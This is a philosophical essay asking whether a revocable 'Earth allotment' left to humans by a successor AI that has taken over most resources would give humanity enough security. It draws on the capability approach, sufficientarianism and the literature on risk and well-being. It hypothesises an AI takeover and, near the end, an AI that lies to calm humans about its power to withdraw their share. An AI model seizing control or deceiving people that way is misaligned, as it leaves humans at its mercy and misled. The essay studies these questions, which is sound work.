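# Security of functioning and whether a revocable allotment would be enough for humanity

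## What is a revocable allotment, and what does it mean to have enough?

Security of functioning is an idea from the philosophy of disadvantage. Functionings are the things a person actually does or is, such as eating well, having a home or keeping good company. A functioning is secure when the person has good prospects of sustaining it without giving up other important ones. If two people live equally well this year but one is likely to lose her home and income next year, they are still equal on a measure of how they live now. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit object to this and count insecurity as a disadvantage in itself.

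A revocable allotment is a share of resources that one party leaves to another and can take back. A small example is a home rented from a landlord who can end the lease without notice. Writers on artificial intelligence have raised the possibility of a very large one, in which AI systems replace humans in controlling most resources and decisions but leave them a share, perhaps all of Earth. People might live better on that share than most people do now, but they would keep it only as long as the AI systems let them. Whether they would have enough depends on what "enough" means.

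### Functioning and capability

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach because he thought that income and happiness were poor guides to how well people live. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person chooses to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* lists being well nourished, getting married and travelling among its examples of functionings. Legal permission is not enough, because someone with a right to travel still lacks the capability if they have no money, no usable road or a body that cannot manage the journey.

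Sen illustrates the difference between functioning and capability with two people who are equally undernourished. One is fasting for religious reasons and could eat if he wished, while the other is starving because she is poor. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but only the man has the capability to be well nourished. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* draws the lesson that an evaluation has to consider both what people achieve and what they were free to achieve.

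Sen took the point further with the case of someone who chooses one of several ways of living and then loses access to all the others. Her life goes on exactly as before, but Sen thought it reasonable to say that her standard of living had fallen somewhat. If he is right, how well off someone is depends partly on what could happen. This gives some support to the view that a revocable share is worth less than a permanent one, but the support is limited. Sen's case concerns what the person herself could choose, while revocability concerns what somebody else could do to her. Capability is also usually a fact about the present. The fasting man can eat tonight, but it doesn't follow that he will be able to eat next month.

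### Having enough

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires that everyone have enough. The level at which someone has enough is the sufficiency threshold, and claims below it weigh far more than claims above it. Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in 1987. On his account, a person has enough money when she is content with what she has, or could reasonably be content with it. He thought that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some people had more than others.

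Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, divides sufficientarianism into three claims. The priority claim is that we have reasons to put benefits in some ranges ahead of benefits in others, and that these reasons do not depend on serving a further goal such as equality. The continuum claim is that at least two of these ranges lie on a single scale, so people above and below the threshold differ in how much they have of the same good. The deficiency claim is that benefits in the lower range take priority, so someone short of food has a stronger claim to a loaf of bread than someone with plenty.

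Sufficientarians disagree about how much stronger claims below the threshold are. Some give these claims absolute priority, so that no benefit above the threshold, however large and however many people enjoy it, can outweigh a benefit below it. Others give them extra weight that a big enough gain elsewhere can overcome. On both views, the urgency of a claim changes at the threshold. Prioritarians also favour the worse off, but they have no such threshold, because they think a benefit matters more the worse off the person is. Strict egalitarians have none either, since they care about the gaps between people.

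Sufficientarians also disagree about what happens above the threshold. On the "negative thesis", no further principles of distribution apply once people have enough. On the "shift thesis", which Liam Shields proposed, our reasons for benefiting people change at the threshold but do not disappear. Paula Casal gives a good counterexample to the negative thesis. A hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort receives a donation of luxuries, and its administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Every patient still has enough, but the decision looks unfair. Timmer replies that this counts against only one version of sufficientarianism, since the three claims are compatible with almost any rule about distribution above the threshold.

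The disagreement has large consequences when the other party is an AI. If the negative thesis is correct and humans on Earth have enough, they have no complaint of justice about how everything beyond Earth is distributed. If the shift thesis is correct, they may still have a claim to more, but a weaker one, and it might have to compete with much stronger claims. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the possibility of digital minds whose claims to resources and influence are stronger than any human's. If such minds existed, the claim to enough would probably be the strongest claim humans had, so it matters what that claim includes.

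An old worry about thresholds is that they are arbitrary, since any threshold could have been set a little higher or lower. Timmer answers by separating "natural" thresholds, which are supposed to be discoverable facts, such as a calorie-intake threshold in poverty research, from "political" ones, which people adopt because they cannot give the best account of what they owe each other without drawing a line somewhere. A political threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still legitimate if people set it by a fair democratic procedure and can challenge it. Humans and a much more powerful AI could follow such a procedure only in part. Humans could vote on what counts as enough for them, but the AI that decides the actual size of their share would not have to take part in the vote or accept the result.

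Thresholds of both kinds usually mark a level at a moment. In Timmer's scheme, the scale consists of the different levels of a good that a person can have, and the threshold is a point on that scale. The scale does not include how long she will stay at her level or how likely she is to stay there. This seems natural partly because some of the aims behind thresholds can be met completely. Timmer's example is freedom from deprivation. Once someone is free from deprivation, it adds nothing relevant to say that she is extremely free from it. This helps to explain why the threshold is not arbitrary, but it also obscures the fact that two people who are both entirely free from deprivation today can have very different prospects of being free from it in ten years. Timmer's three claims do not rule out a scale that includes such prospects, though a threshold on that scale would differ from the usual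 one.

### Enough for each person and enough for humanity

Sufficientarians mostly write about the claims of individual people, but an allotment to humanity raises a further claim that is not simply the sum of those. Suppose everyone now alive lived out a long and comfortable life on Earth, no more children were born, and the AI then took the planet for something else. Each of those people might have had enough throughout life, but humanity would be extinct.

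Baum and Owe (2022), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, touch on this difference in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They ask whether humans should let something morally superior replace them if that meant that all humans would die. They list several intuitions against it, including that the disappearance of humanity would be a great loss, and that it is unfair and asks too much to have people bring about their own deaths and those of their friends and families. Of these two, only the second is a complaint that living people could make on their own behalf. By preserving humanity, Baum and Owe mean that it may change but may not go extinct.

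Humanity could also have an ample share in total and divide it so badly that a billion people went hungry. In Martha Nussbaum's version of the capability approach, a decent political order must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each of ten central capabilities, and a shortfall in one is a failure of justice however well people do in the rest. One of the ten is control over one's environment, which is hard to reconcile with living on a share that somebody else can take back.

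Humanity has enough if each person, now and in later generations, can live above the threshold, and if humans together have what they need to continue and to run their own affairs. These two conditions have different time spans. A guarantee that lasted 120 years would outlast nearly everyone now alive, but it would cover very little of what humanity could ask for.

### The Earth allotment

The Earth allotment is a hypothetical example, not a forecast. In it, humans live well on Earth, with food, health and good company, and govern themselves through whatever institutions they like. A successor AI, meaning AI systems that have taken over most resources and decisions from humans, controls the rest of the Solar System and everything beyond it. The AI does not interfere on Earth, but it could end the arrangement at any time, in whole or in part, and nobody could stop it. Withdrawal means taking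 back any of the allotment against the will of the humans who depend on it.

Humans in this example are enormously poorer than the AI, but that need not put them below the threshold. Sen observed that the same capability can require more goods in a richer society, because joining in with neighbours costs more when they have cars and televisions. These humans have other humans for neighbours, so the AI's wealth does not obviously raise the cost of a decent life among them.

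The example has three variants.

- In variant A the AI may change its mind. It leaves Earth alone today, and only its present inclination keeps it from doing otherwise tomorrow.
- In variant B the AI is certain to stay kind. It still has the power to end the arrangement, but it will never use it.
- In variant C something outside the AI's will prevents withdrawal, whatever the AI comes to want.

Variant B assumes a certainty that nobody could have in practice. This removes the risk but leaves the power in place, so we can ask whether the power alone is objectionable, as philosophers who write about domination believe. Variant C differs from the basic case because the AI cannot withdraw the allotment, so humans are no longer at its mercy. The example doesn't specify what stops the AI from withdrawing it.

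### Proposals to reserve Earth for humans

Some serious proposals resemble the Earth allotment. *Sanctuary for Humans*, an online post, proposes walling off Earth or the Solar System after advanced AI arrives and keeping it for humans forever. It argues that if humans manage to build AI safely, they will probably decide what becomes of the universe, and that fear for their own survival will bias how they think about futures full of digital minds or other strange beings. Promising sanctuary to everyone now alive would remove that fear and would use only one planet or star system out of perhaps a septillion (10²⁴) systems within reach. The post moves between "currently alive humans" and humans in general, and so between the personal claim and humanity's claim.

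Baum and Owe's plan, the Earth-Cosmos Binary of their title, has the same structure. Humans and other life keep Earth and some region around it, and the rest of the accessible cosmos is used for what they call radical optimization, which means rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible. They see this as a compromise in which neither side gives up much. The Sun is one of 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars in the Milky Way, which is one of a similar number of galaxies, so there are between 10²² and 10²⁴ stars in total. Nick Bostrom had earlier suggested a more generous split that would keep the whole Milky Way for humans and other Earth life, and Baum and Owe trace the idea further back to science fiction of the 1990s. Baum alone published an article of the same title in *Futures* in April 2026, and he calls it "a rough proposal" in the publications list on his website.

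Humans draw the boundary in both plans, while in the Earth allotment the AI already has control. A commenter under the sanctuary post describes something closer to the Earth allotment. The commenter distinguishes two levels of success, one in which humanity survives and one in which it also keeps control of the future. The commenter thinks an AI with only slight kindness towards humans would let humanity survive but keep control of the future for itself. The plans also contain little detail on how the boundary would hold. In the post, the safeguard is the promise itself. Baum and Owe acknowledge in a footnote that a failed attempt at radical optimization might breach the boundary and destroy what is of value on Earth too. Such a reserve could turn out to be any of the three variants, depending on who or what kept the promise.

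By the usual measure, this would make no difference to the people living there. We can compare the three variants without deciding how much health counts against, say, company, because they match on each functioning. People in all three eat equally well, are equally healthy, have the same friends and vote in the same elections. If having enough means reaching a certain level at a given moment, anyone who has enough in variant C also has enough in variant A. Does any variant give humans less than enough, if all three give them the same level today?

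## How can security be part of the measure of disadvantage?

We can tell the three variants apart only if we measure people's prospects as well as their present level. Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) propose such a measure in *Disadvantage*. They start from the capability approach but criticize its defenders for concentrating on the freedom to achieve functionings and neglecting the freedom to sustain them.

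Wolff and de-Shalit also think that the usual case for moving from functionings to capabilities is weaker than it looks. We can more or less observe how someone functions, but her capabilities depend on what she could achieve by choosing differently. If she can afford a theatre ticket or a good meal but not both, a full description of her options has to list every such combination. This extra work mainly lets us give the right answer about Sen's rich man who fasts. Rich people who fast until their health suffers are rare, and Wolff and de-Shalit wonder whether it is worth changing the whole measure just to avoid giving them food vouchers.

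### The freedom to sustain a functioning

Two of Sen's other examples interest them more. In the Sundarban, a forest on the southern edge of Bangladesh and West Bengal, very poor people collect wild honey for a living, which sells for a decent price in the city. The forest is also home to the Royal Bengal tiger, which a hunting ban protects, and tigers kill some fifty or more of the collectors every year. The other example is Kedra Mia, a Muslim day labourer who looked for work in a Hindu neighbourhood of Dhaka in troubled times. He knew it was dangerous, but his family would otherwise have starved. Hindus knifed him in the street, and he later died.

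Hundreds of millions of people are about as poor as the honey gatherers, but the gatherers also face danger from tigers. That danger disadvantages even those who come home. In *Disability Among Equals*, Wolff (2004) extends this claim to a gatherer who never learns about the tigers and lives to old age, though he concedes that it is hard to find arguments either way.

Wolff and de-Shalit count only involuntary risks as part of disadvantage, leaving out those that people take for the thrill or in the hope of greater gain. Starting a relationship or having a child is risky, for example, but it would be odd to call new parents disadvantaged for that reason. A risk is involuntary when the person has no reasonable alternative, even if nobody uses force. Kedra Mia chose to go out that day, but only because staying at home was worse. One risk can be bigger than another because the harm is more likely,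 because it is more serious, or because it may bring further risks with it, as homelessness does.

Wolff and de-Shalit describe a case from the Israeli Negev, where sewage and chemical waste from settlements and industries to the north ran into an open gorge near a Bedouin village. The waste contaminated the wells, and children who avoided the gorge on their way to school had to cross a dangerous road. The families could not afford houses elsewhere, and most of the surrounding land was closed to them. Wolff and de-Shalit consider these people disadvantaged whether or not they knew about the risks and however well they were functioning at the time. The case ended fairly well because a group of law students took it to Israel's Supreme Court and won. Humans on the Earth allotment could not get help this way, because nobody could make the AI obey a court's judgment.

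### How risk does harm

A person who lives with a risk of this kind can suffer in six ways.

- She may actually lose the functioning, as a tenant under constant threat of eviction may lose her home.
- She may become anxious, which can damage her health and leave her unable to enjoy herself. Many feared losses never happen, while the fear can be there every day, so this may be the most important part of insecurity.
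- She may pay to make the loss less likely or less severe. Someone who is afraid of attack in the street may take taxis everywhere or stop going out.
- She may pay to soften the consequences if the loss comes, for example by buying insurance or by taking a second job and seeing less of her family.
- She may put off marriage, children and other plans. Wolff and de-Shalit call this "planning blight", after the way houses near the possible route of a new road become very hard to sell until officials decide whether to build it.
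- She may stop planning altogether, even where planning would make sense. They describe this as a paralysis of the will, in which much of the world seems to be beyond her control when it is not.

Of the harms on the list, only the loss itself requires that the risk be real. The others depend on what people believe, and people can badly misjudge risks. Wolff and de-Shalit mention that people often worry more about nuclear power stations than about the natural radon under their homes, which may be a larger risk. In variant B, the AI will never withdraw the allotment, but humans who did not know this could still suffer everything on the list except the loss. In variant A, people who had no idea that the AI could change its mind would be at risk of the loss but would suffer nothing else on the list. Whether the risk alone harms them if the loss never comes is a separate dispute.

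Some of the remedies would also be missing. Insurance works because the people who lose can draw on those who don't, but if the AI took back the whole Earth, everyone would lose at once. Humans could insure each other only against partial withdrawals. They would cope better with these if they were already living well, because a loss is most dangerous for people who are already badly off, as Wolff and de-Shalit observe. Losing one friend is worse for someone with very few, and flu kills sick people much more often than healthy ones.

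Wolff and de-Shalit also distinguish three kinds of insecurity by which functionings are at risk. Sometimes the risk is to a single functioning, as when a day labourer may lose his work. Often it spreads, because without wages he cannot buy food either, and they call this cross-category risk. The honey gatherers endanger one functioning to protect another, which they call inverse cross-category risk.

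They illustrate this last kind with a report on food in Israel in 2002–3, when one family in five could not guarantee its children proper nutrition. These families mostly did not go hungry, so measuring only hunger would have shown little wrong. They bought cheap rice and pasta, and the poorer groups consumed 55 per cent as much calcium and 65 per cent as much protein as people who could afford a proper diet. According to the report, 24 per cent of families gave up other basic needs, such as medical supplies or a continuous supply of electricity, to secure their food.

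Fully withdrawing the Earth allotment would be an extreme case of a risk that spreads, because food, shelter, health and company all depend on the same planet. Humans might also give up political freedom to protect their food and homes, for example by no longer criticising the AI in public in the hope of staying in its favour. Insecurity would have caused this loss even if the AI had never asked for their silence.

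### The height-and-width chart

To include security in the measure, Wolff and de-Shalit imagine a bar chart for each person, with one bar for each functioning. The height of a bar represents the person's level, which in the simplest version is her percentile rank in her society, from 0 to 99. The width represents security, which they define as her current power to sustain that level if she tries to. Someone who faces the average risk for her society has a bar of average width. For employment, they suggest a thin bar for a casual labourer, an average one for an employee of a medium-sized company and a very wide one for a tenured professor.

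Expected functioning, a person's level of functioning multiplied by the probability of keeping it, does not show the risk of falling below the threshold for a decent life, which is what a sufficientarian cares about most. Suppose one person has an even chance of keeping an income of $80,000 and will otherwise have nothing, while another is certain of $40,000. Both have an expected income of $40,000. But if a decent life costs $30,000, the first has a 50 per cent chance of falling below the threshold and the second has none.

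Wolff and de-Shalit refuse to multiply the two dimensions, partly because combining them loses important information. They add that precise probabilities are rarely available, and that they want to leave open whether either person in such a case is better off overall. But if nobody says how much height makes up for how little width, we cannot always rank a person with a tall thin bar against one with a short wide bar. We also cannot say whether a tall thin bar, which variant A of the Earth allotment gives everyone, is enough.

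Suppose for now that width depends only on the risk a person faces, whatever the average is. The bars for health, food and company are then equally tall in all three variants. In variant A they are thin, and the more likely the AI is to change its mind, the thinner they are. In variant C nothing the AI might do makes them thinner, so they are wide unless other risks, such as an earthquake or an epidemic, narrow them.

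Variant B is harder to draw, because Wolff and de-Shalit describe width in two ways. They define it as a person's power to sustain her level, but they determine it by the risk she faces. This makes no difference for the professor and the labourer, since tenure both protects the professor and gives her some power to protect herself. In variant B, however, humans face no risk from the AI but have no power to keep what they have if it decided to take it. B therefore looks just like C if width means low risk, and more like A if it means power.

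The risk reading fits better with the rest of their work. They sum up security as a matter of people's prospects, including their probability of success, and Wolff had earlier understood it as "absence of exceptional risk". Their account is therefore close to a probability test, under which security depends on whether the chance of staying above the threshold for the stated period is high enough. That test gives us no reason to prefer C to B. Someone who thinks that B lacks something needs a control test, under which security requires that the people who depend on the allotment control the power to withdraw it.

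### What the interviews can support

Wolff and de-Shalit based their list of functionings partly on interviews. Between July 2004 and January 2005, they and their assistants interviewed 38 adults, about two-thirds of them in Israel and the rest in England. The following winter they questioned about 60 more in Israel, for a total of 98 according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They talked to both users and providers of welfare services, such as unemployed people and social workers, patients and doctors, and refugees and the staff of asylum centres.

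In the first round, interviewees named the functionings they thought essential and then commented on a card that listed fourteen. Ten of these came from Nussbaum, and the other four were complete independence, doing good to others, living within the law and understanding the law. They then chose the three most important and said where they thought the government should spend more or less.

Wolff and de-Shalit say that their results have no statistical weight and that they wanted to demonstrate a method. The review adds that they could have specified how they selected their interviewees. About forty of the people in the second round were social work students who wrote down their answers after a ninety-minute discussion of the research, which is far from a neutral survey. More importantly here, interviewees were asked which functionings are important and what it means to do badly in each, but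 nobody had to choose between a modest but secure life and a better but insecure one. So the interviews support the list much more than they support any particular weight for security.

Asking the people on the Earth allotment might not help either. Wolff and de-Shalit discuss the worry that poor people name fewer basic needs because they have got used to less. They also noticed that their disabled interviewees tended to leave out bodily health, which almost everyone else mentioned. They respond by treating what people say as the start of a conversation, in which the philosopher also interprets and questions it. People born on the allotment might similarly leave out permanence, because they had never had it.

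### Capability security

Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) adopted the idea and renamed it "capability security". She says a policy that gives people a capability does not do enough if they cannot count on having it in the future. Her example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who did not want to return to her abusive husband. A loan from her brothers gave her a range of options in health and employment, but they could demand the money back at any time or make her leave their home. She later borrowed from SEWA, an Indian organisation for self-employed women, and could keep up the payments as long as she worked regularly.

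Vasanti's first loan is a revocable allotment on a small scale. Her options were insecure because her brothers could ask for the money back, though Nussbaum does not say that they were unkind or likely to do so. This sounds closer to the control test than anything in Wolff and de-Shalit's chart, although it could also be a point about risk, since her brothers might have changed their minds. The SEWA loan still left Vasanti with a lender, but keeping its benefits depended mostly on her own work.

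Nussbaum also insists that security is an objective matter. Feeling secure is part of emotional health, but a government that bewitched its people into feeling secure would not have made them so. Likewise, an AI that comforted humans with false promises would not make them more secure. For each capability, she asks how well it is protected from the whims of the market and from power politics. Her example is a written constitution that is hard to amend, which she says works only if people can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges.

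Nussbaum criticizes a related idea, the "fertile functioning", which tends to promote other functionings. Wolff and de-Shalit think affiliation, meaning good relations with other people, is fertile. Nussbaum objects that they do not make clear whether the functioning or the capability does the good, and she suspects they liked the alliteration. In their reply, *On Fertile Functionings* (2013), de-Shalit and Wolff treat capability security as their own idea under a new name, though they still put it in terms of functioning. They say it matters to people both to sustain their level of functioning over time and to be free from the worry that comes with ongoing risk.

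The difference in wording matters for someone like the fasting man, who wants to be sure that he could eat next year but does not care whether he will. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Wolff and de-Shalit's full view is that people should have genuine opportunities for secure functionings, which leaves them free to decline. It hardly matters for the Earth allotment, since withdrawing the allotment would take away both the food and the freedom to get it.

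### Who is the comparison when everyone shares the risk?

So far the width of a bar has depended only on the risk a person faces. On Wolff and de-Shalit's own rule, it depends on how that risk compares with the average in her society. If the AI would take back the whole Earth or nothing, every human faces the same risk of withdrawal, so everyone has bars of average width in both variant A and variant C. The heights have the same defect if they are percentile ranks, because nobody's rank would change if everyone lost half of their food.

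This is less of a mistake than it sounds, because Wolff and de-Shalit designed the chart to help governments find the worst-off people in a society, and it does that well. It would still work for some partial withdrawals. If the AI were likely to want Australia first, Australians would have thinner bars than other people.

They also note that if a war or an environmental threat puts a whole population at risk, everyone is worse off than before. They ask whether disadvantage is relative to other people, to one's own earlier situation, to an absolute standard or to some combination of these, but leave the question open because they are mainly interested in risks that fall on part of a population. Their formal definition counts people as disadvantaged when their functionings become insecure involuntarily, or when they have to endanger some functionings to secure others in a way that other people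 do not. Only the second condition clearly requires a comparison with other people, so the first may cover a risk that everyone shares.

Before choosing a comparison, we have to ask whether the risk is involuntary. Suppose an earlier generation built the AI in the hope of becoming rich, knowing that it might take over. Wolff and de-Shalit would not count the risk as a disadvantage to these people, because they took it for greater gain. But the rule applies to people one at a time, so the risk would still count as a disadvantage to those who opposed the project and everyone born afterwards. In a note, Wolff and de-Shalit accept that many people might agree to bear more risk for the sake of progress if consulted first, though they regard this as a point about procedure. Such consent could remove the complaint of those who gave it, but not that of their grandchildren.

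We could compare people on the allotment with past humans, but the result depends heavily on which ones we pick. Most people in history lived with crop failures, epidemics and wars, so even variant A could look secure compared with their lives. It might look secure for humanity too, if the AI protected Earth from asteroids and nuclear war and was unlikely to change its mind. But no single party outside humanity could take everything from past humans at will. One option that Wolff and de-Shalit raise is to compare people only with their own earlier situation. On that comparison, the first generation on the allotment may have become less secure, but their grandchildren have not, because they have never lived any other way. It would be strange if the grandchildren had no complaint when the AI could do exactly the same thing to them.

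Comparing humans with the AI avoids this, since the AI is there in every generation. It controls almost everything, and nobody can evict it. Wolff and de-Shalit want a society of equals as well as a fair distribution, so they might have some sympathy with the comparison. But it is not clear that humans and the AI belong to one society, or that an AI has functionings such as nourishment or good company. If we compared only how secure each side's position was, humans would seem to do better whenever the AI did worse. For example, a second AI that threatened the first would narrow the gap, though it would probably make life on Earth more dangerous. The comparison may reveal an objectionable inequality, but we cannot tell from it whether humans have enough.

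An absolute standard fits that question better. It would set a maximum acceptable risk of withdrawal over some period, and everyone could fail it at once. Variants B and C would pass, but Variant A would fail if the AI was too likely to change its mind, even though nobody on Earth was worse off than anyone else.

It is hard to decide where to set the threshold for security. Nussbaum warns against thresholds that no country could meet and against ones that are easy to meet but fall short of what human dignity requires. A standard that demanded no risk at all would imply that nobody has ever had enough security. Past humans are evidence of what is achievable, though they make a poor standard by themselves. The combination that Wolff and de-Shalit mention would allow for this use of past humans.

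Even an absolute standard applies to people one by one. Nussbaum holds that capabilities belong first to individual persons and only derivatively to groups, and Wolff and de-Shalit draw a chart for each person, so there is no bar for humanity as a whole. Under a guarantee that lasted only 120 years, nearly everyone alive at the start would have wide bars for life. To show what was wrong with that guarantee, we would have to draw charts for people not yet born and decide what to draw for people who would never be born.

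## Is insecurity bad for people even if the loss never comes?

Wolff thought a honey gatherer was disadvantaged even if he never learned about the tigers and lived to old age, but he admitted that arguments either way were hard to find. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, offers several against Wolff's view. Herington thinks a risk that nobody notices and that never leads to harm does not make a person's life go worse.

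Herington compares three women who have lived equally good lives up to their thirtieth birthday, when each has a heart scan. Ava's scan shows a defect that has a 30 per cent chance of killing her suddenly in any given year, and her doctors tell her so. Bao has the same defect, but because of a laboratory mix-up her doctors tell her that she is healthy, and nobody ever discovers the mistake. Carol is healthy and knows it. Over the next ten years they make the same choices and have the same successes and failures. All three die in car accidents on their fortieth birthday.

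Ava and Bao were lucky to get that far, since someone who faces a 30 per cent chance of death every year has only about a 3 per cent chance of surviving for ten years. At thirty, anyone would rather be Carol than Bao. Herington agrees, and he accepts that security matters when we judge in advance who is more disadvantaged, but he asks whether Bao's life was worse than Carol's when we look back on both from the end. Much of Wolff and de-Shalit's account still holds whatever the answer, because governments have to compare people whose futures are still uncertain.

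### Actual, believed and felt security

Herington distinguishes three senses of security. The first is the actual chance that a person will enjoy some good, given how the world is now. The second is the chance she thinks she has. The third is a feeling of calm assurance, which need not follow from either. Someone with an anxiety disorder can believe she is safe and still feel afraid, and an undocumented migrant on medication for anxiety can feel calm while expecting to lose his job and home.

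Ava had a low chance of survival, knew it and presumably feared it. Carol was safe and unafraid. Almost everyone can agree that Ava's life went worse than Carol's, so the dispute is about Bao, who believed and felt that she was safe when she was not.

Felt security is the easiest of the three to defend as good in itself. Any theory that counts pleasant and unpleasant experiences towards well-being can explain why Ava's dread made her life worse. Some people enjoy fear, as on theme park rides, but Herington replies that they do so when it is brief and the danger is small or simulated. People who live with constant threats to their basic needs don't call their fear exhilarating. He thinks the risk that calm people will walk into danger shows only that calm can lead to harm later, and that the best combination may be accurate beliefs with calmer feelings than those beliefs would justify.

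### A desire to be safe

Claire Finkelstein, a philosopher of law, holds that exposure to risk is itself a harm. Her argument, as Herington sets it out, starts from our preference for a lower chance of being hurt. Few people regret paying for insurance they never had to use, which suggests they wanted the protection and not just the payout. If a life goes better when the person gets what she wants, then Bao's life went worse than Carol's, because Bao wanted to be free of such risks and was not.

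Herington answers with a dilemma about which desires count. If our actual desires count, we benefit whenever they come true, even if they rest on a mistake or we never find out. Someone who reaches for a glass of awful sherry, thinking it is chardonnay, would benefit from drinking it. Someone who hoped that a stranger on the subway found him attractive would be better off if the stranger did, even if he never learned of it. Herington finds this implausible. But if people benefit only when they also believe that their desire has come true, Bao loses nothing, since she believed that she was safe.

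Now suppose that the desires that count are the ones we would have if we were fully rational and fully informed. A fully informed Bao would know about her defect, but she would also know that it would never affect her. It is hard to see why she would still want to be rid of it.

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, thinks that Finkelstein can escape this dilemma. On the first side, getting what we want could be good for us in one respect but bad overall, which would explain cases like the sherry. On the other side, we can be fully informed about our circumstances without knowing how things will turn out. Bowen imagines someone who wants cherry pie and does not know he has developed an allergy that causes a reaction half the time. We can ask what he would want if he knew about the allergy and its odds but not whether he would react today. Likewise, if Bao knew only about her defect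 and its odds, she would certainly want to be rid of it.

But Bowen rejects Finkelstein's conclusion for another reason, which I think is the better objection. We want some things only as a means to something else. He borrows the case of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can go skiing. It snows, but Dan doesn't go, so the snow does him no good. In the same way, most of us want to avoid the risk of harm because we want to avoid harm, so if the harm never comes, we have what we really wanted.

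To test this, Bowen imagines a woman who does not mind whether she suffers a certain harm, because she would be fully compensated for it, including for any anxiety. She still wants not to be at risk of it. This desire seems very odd, which suggests that ordinary desires for safety depend on the desire not to be harmed. Bowen allows that a few people may want safety for its own sake, and that risk might then harm them. But risk matters morally in many more cases, so this kind of harm cannot explain its importance.

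Most of what humans on the Earth allotment want from permanence is probably like what Dan wants in the snow example. They want to go on having food, homes and each other. If the AI never takes these away, it has not frustrated those desires, however likely it was to do so. Some people might also want humans not to live at anyone's mercy, whatever happens to their food and homes. This desire is not odd in the way that Bowen's example is. But it isn't a desire for lower risk, because it would remain unsatisfied in variant B, where there is no risk.

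### Making plans

In *Security, Knowledge and Well-being* (2011), Stephen John gives a different argument for the importance of actual security. He connects the value of security with what creatures of limited knowledge need in order to act, and denies that we can understand that value as freedom from fear.

Herington reconstructs the argument as follows. A person is worse off if she cannot make reasonable plans. A plan is reasonable only if the beliefs behind it are likely to be true, and nearly every plan assumes that the planner will stay alive and well enough to carry it out. Someone whose vital needs are actually insecure cannot reasonably assume this, so she cannot make reasonable plans and is worse off, whether she knows it or not. Bao may have spent her thirties saving for a house by the sea, but on John's account she could never reasonably plan for one.

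Herington replies by adding a fourth woman, Dina, who wrongly believes that she has Ava's defect despite plenty of evidence against it. Ava and Dina both make only short and hasty plans, achieve little and die at the same age. John's view implies that Dina was better off, because her vital needs were secure and she could have made reasonable plans if she had paid attention to the evidence. Herington cannot see how this helped her, because we have to plan with the beliefs we have, and hers limited her plans just as Ava's did.

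He then asks why planning might be good apart from helping us get what we want. It may give us an understanding of what we are doing. It may be part of achievement, since someone who builds a business worth a million dollars has achieved more than someone who inherits a million. Or it may be what unifies a life over time. Bao could have all these benefits. Accurate beliefs would have made her plans more likely to succeed, but she did not need them to make plans or carry them out. Herington concludes that planning requires people to believe they are secure, but not to be secure.

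Daemen (2022), in *Being Sure and Living Well*, thinks that even this is too strong, because plans can be conditional. Someone can rationally plan to start a family if she finds a caring partner, without believing that she will find one. She only has to avoid believing that she won't. Ava could plan in the same way if she did not believe that she would definitely die first.

The difference matters for the Earth allotment because humans could not be sure of keeping it in variant A. If Herington is right, people who doubted that the AI would leave them alone for another thirty years could not rationally plan that far ahead. If Daemen is right, they could still plan to restore a forest if the AI left them alone that long, unless they thought it would not.

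How far ahead humans could plan would depend on the annual chance of withdrawal. Suppose people believe an arrangement will end before a certain date only when they think that more likely than not. With Ava's 30 per cent chance a year, loss becomes more likely than not within two years, which fits Herington's remark that she could not plan further ahead than that. With a 1 per cent annual chance, withdrawal would not become more likely than not for 69 years. That is long enough for most plans one person makes, including having children, but not for the plans a civilisation might make.

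### Should beliefs and feelings match the facts?

Daemen agrees with Herington's central point that the fact that we will enjoy something tomorrow does not make us better off today. If a woman is sure to keep a pleasant house, the house will be good for her next year, but the fact that she will have it adds nothing to her life now. Daemen disagrees with him about what full security is and how its parts work together.

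She defines security as the top of a scale, which people reach when they are in fact bound to enjoy a good, believe that they will, and have no fear about it. Someone whose employer is about to extend her contract, but who doesn't know this and worries about losing her job, does not yet have full job security.

Daemen thinks that believed security mainly spares people the precautions that Wolff and de-Shalit describe. It also lets them prepare for good things, as when someone who expects a job in another town looks for a home there early. These benefits are fully worth having only if the belief is true. A man who assumes he will always be healthy and buys no insurance saves the premiums, but he may be unable to pay for treatment when he falls ill. Similarly, freedom from fear is pleasant and helps people sleep and concentrate, but fear can help someone run away from a robber in time.

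She adds a more controversial reason for wanting the three to match. She believes well-being consists partly in things outside our experience, so a real friend is worth more than someone who only seems to be one. We might then say that a true belief in one's safety is worth more than a false one, even if nobody ever acts on either. She expects some readers to reject this.

Daemen thinks complete security has its own costs. It can rob us of pleasant surprises, and a life without difficulty gives us fewer chances to become resilient. Something that is good for us now may also become bad for us. Daemen enjoyed sharing a house with twelve other students, but it would have been bad for her if she had been forced to stay there after she graduated. This is a reason to be careful about making every detail of an allotment permanent, since later generations might want to live differently from the first,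 but it doesn't justify letting somebody else take the allotment away.

### Could reassurance be enough?

On the Earth allotment the facts and people's beliefs can come apart in the same ways as they do for the four women.

| Situation of humans | Actual risk from the AI | What humans believe | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, and they know it | Yes | They are at risk | Ava |
| Variant A, but they don't know it | Yes | They are safe | Bao |
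| Variant B or C, but they don't trust it | No | They are at risk | Dina |
| Variant B or C, and they know it | No | They are safe | Carol |

Herington's view implies that lives in the second and fourth situations are equally good if withdrawal never comes and they are otherwise alike. Lives in the first and third would be worse, because people would be afraid and find it harder to plan. If an AI in variant A told humans that withdrawal was impossible, and they believed it and felt calm, they would therefore have everything he counts as directly good about security. The AI would not have to give up any power or make withdrawal less likely.

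This looks like a serious objection, but some of its force comes from claims that Herington does not make. He thinks that actual security matters in advance, because people without it are more likely to lose what they have, and that we may have duties not to leave others at grave risk. He can also say that the lie is wrong and accept Nussbaum's point that bewitched citizens are not secure. He denies only that their insecurity would make their lives worse if nothing happened to them.

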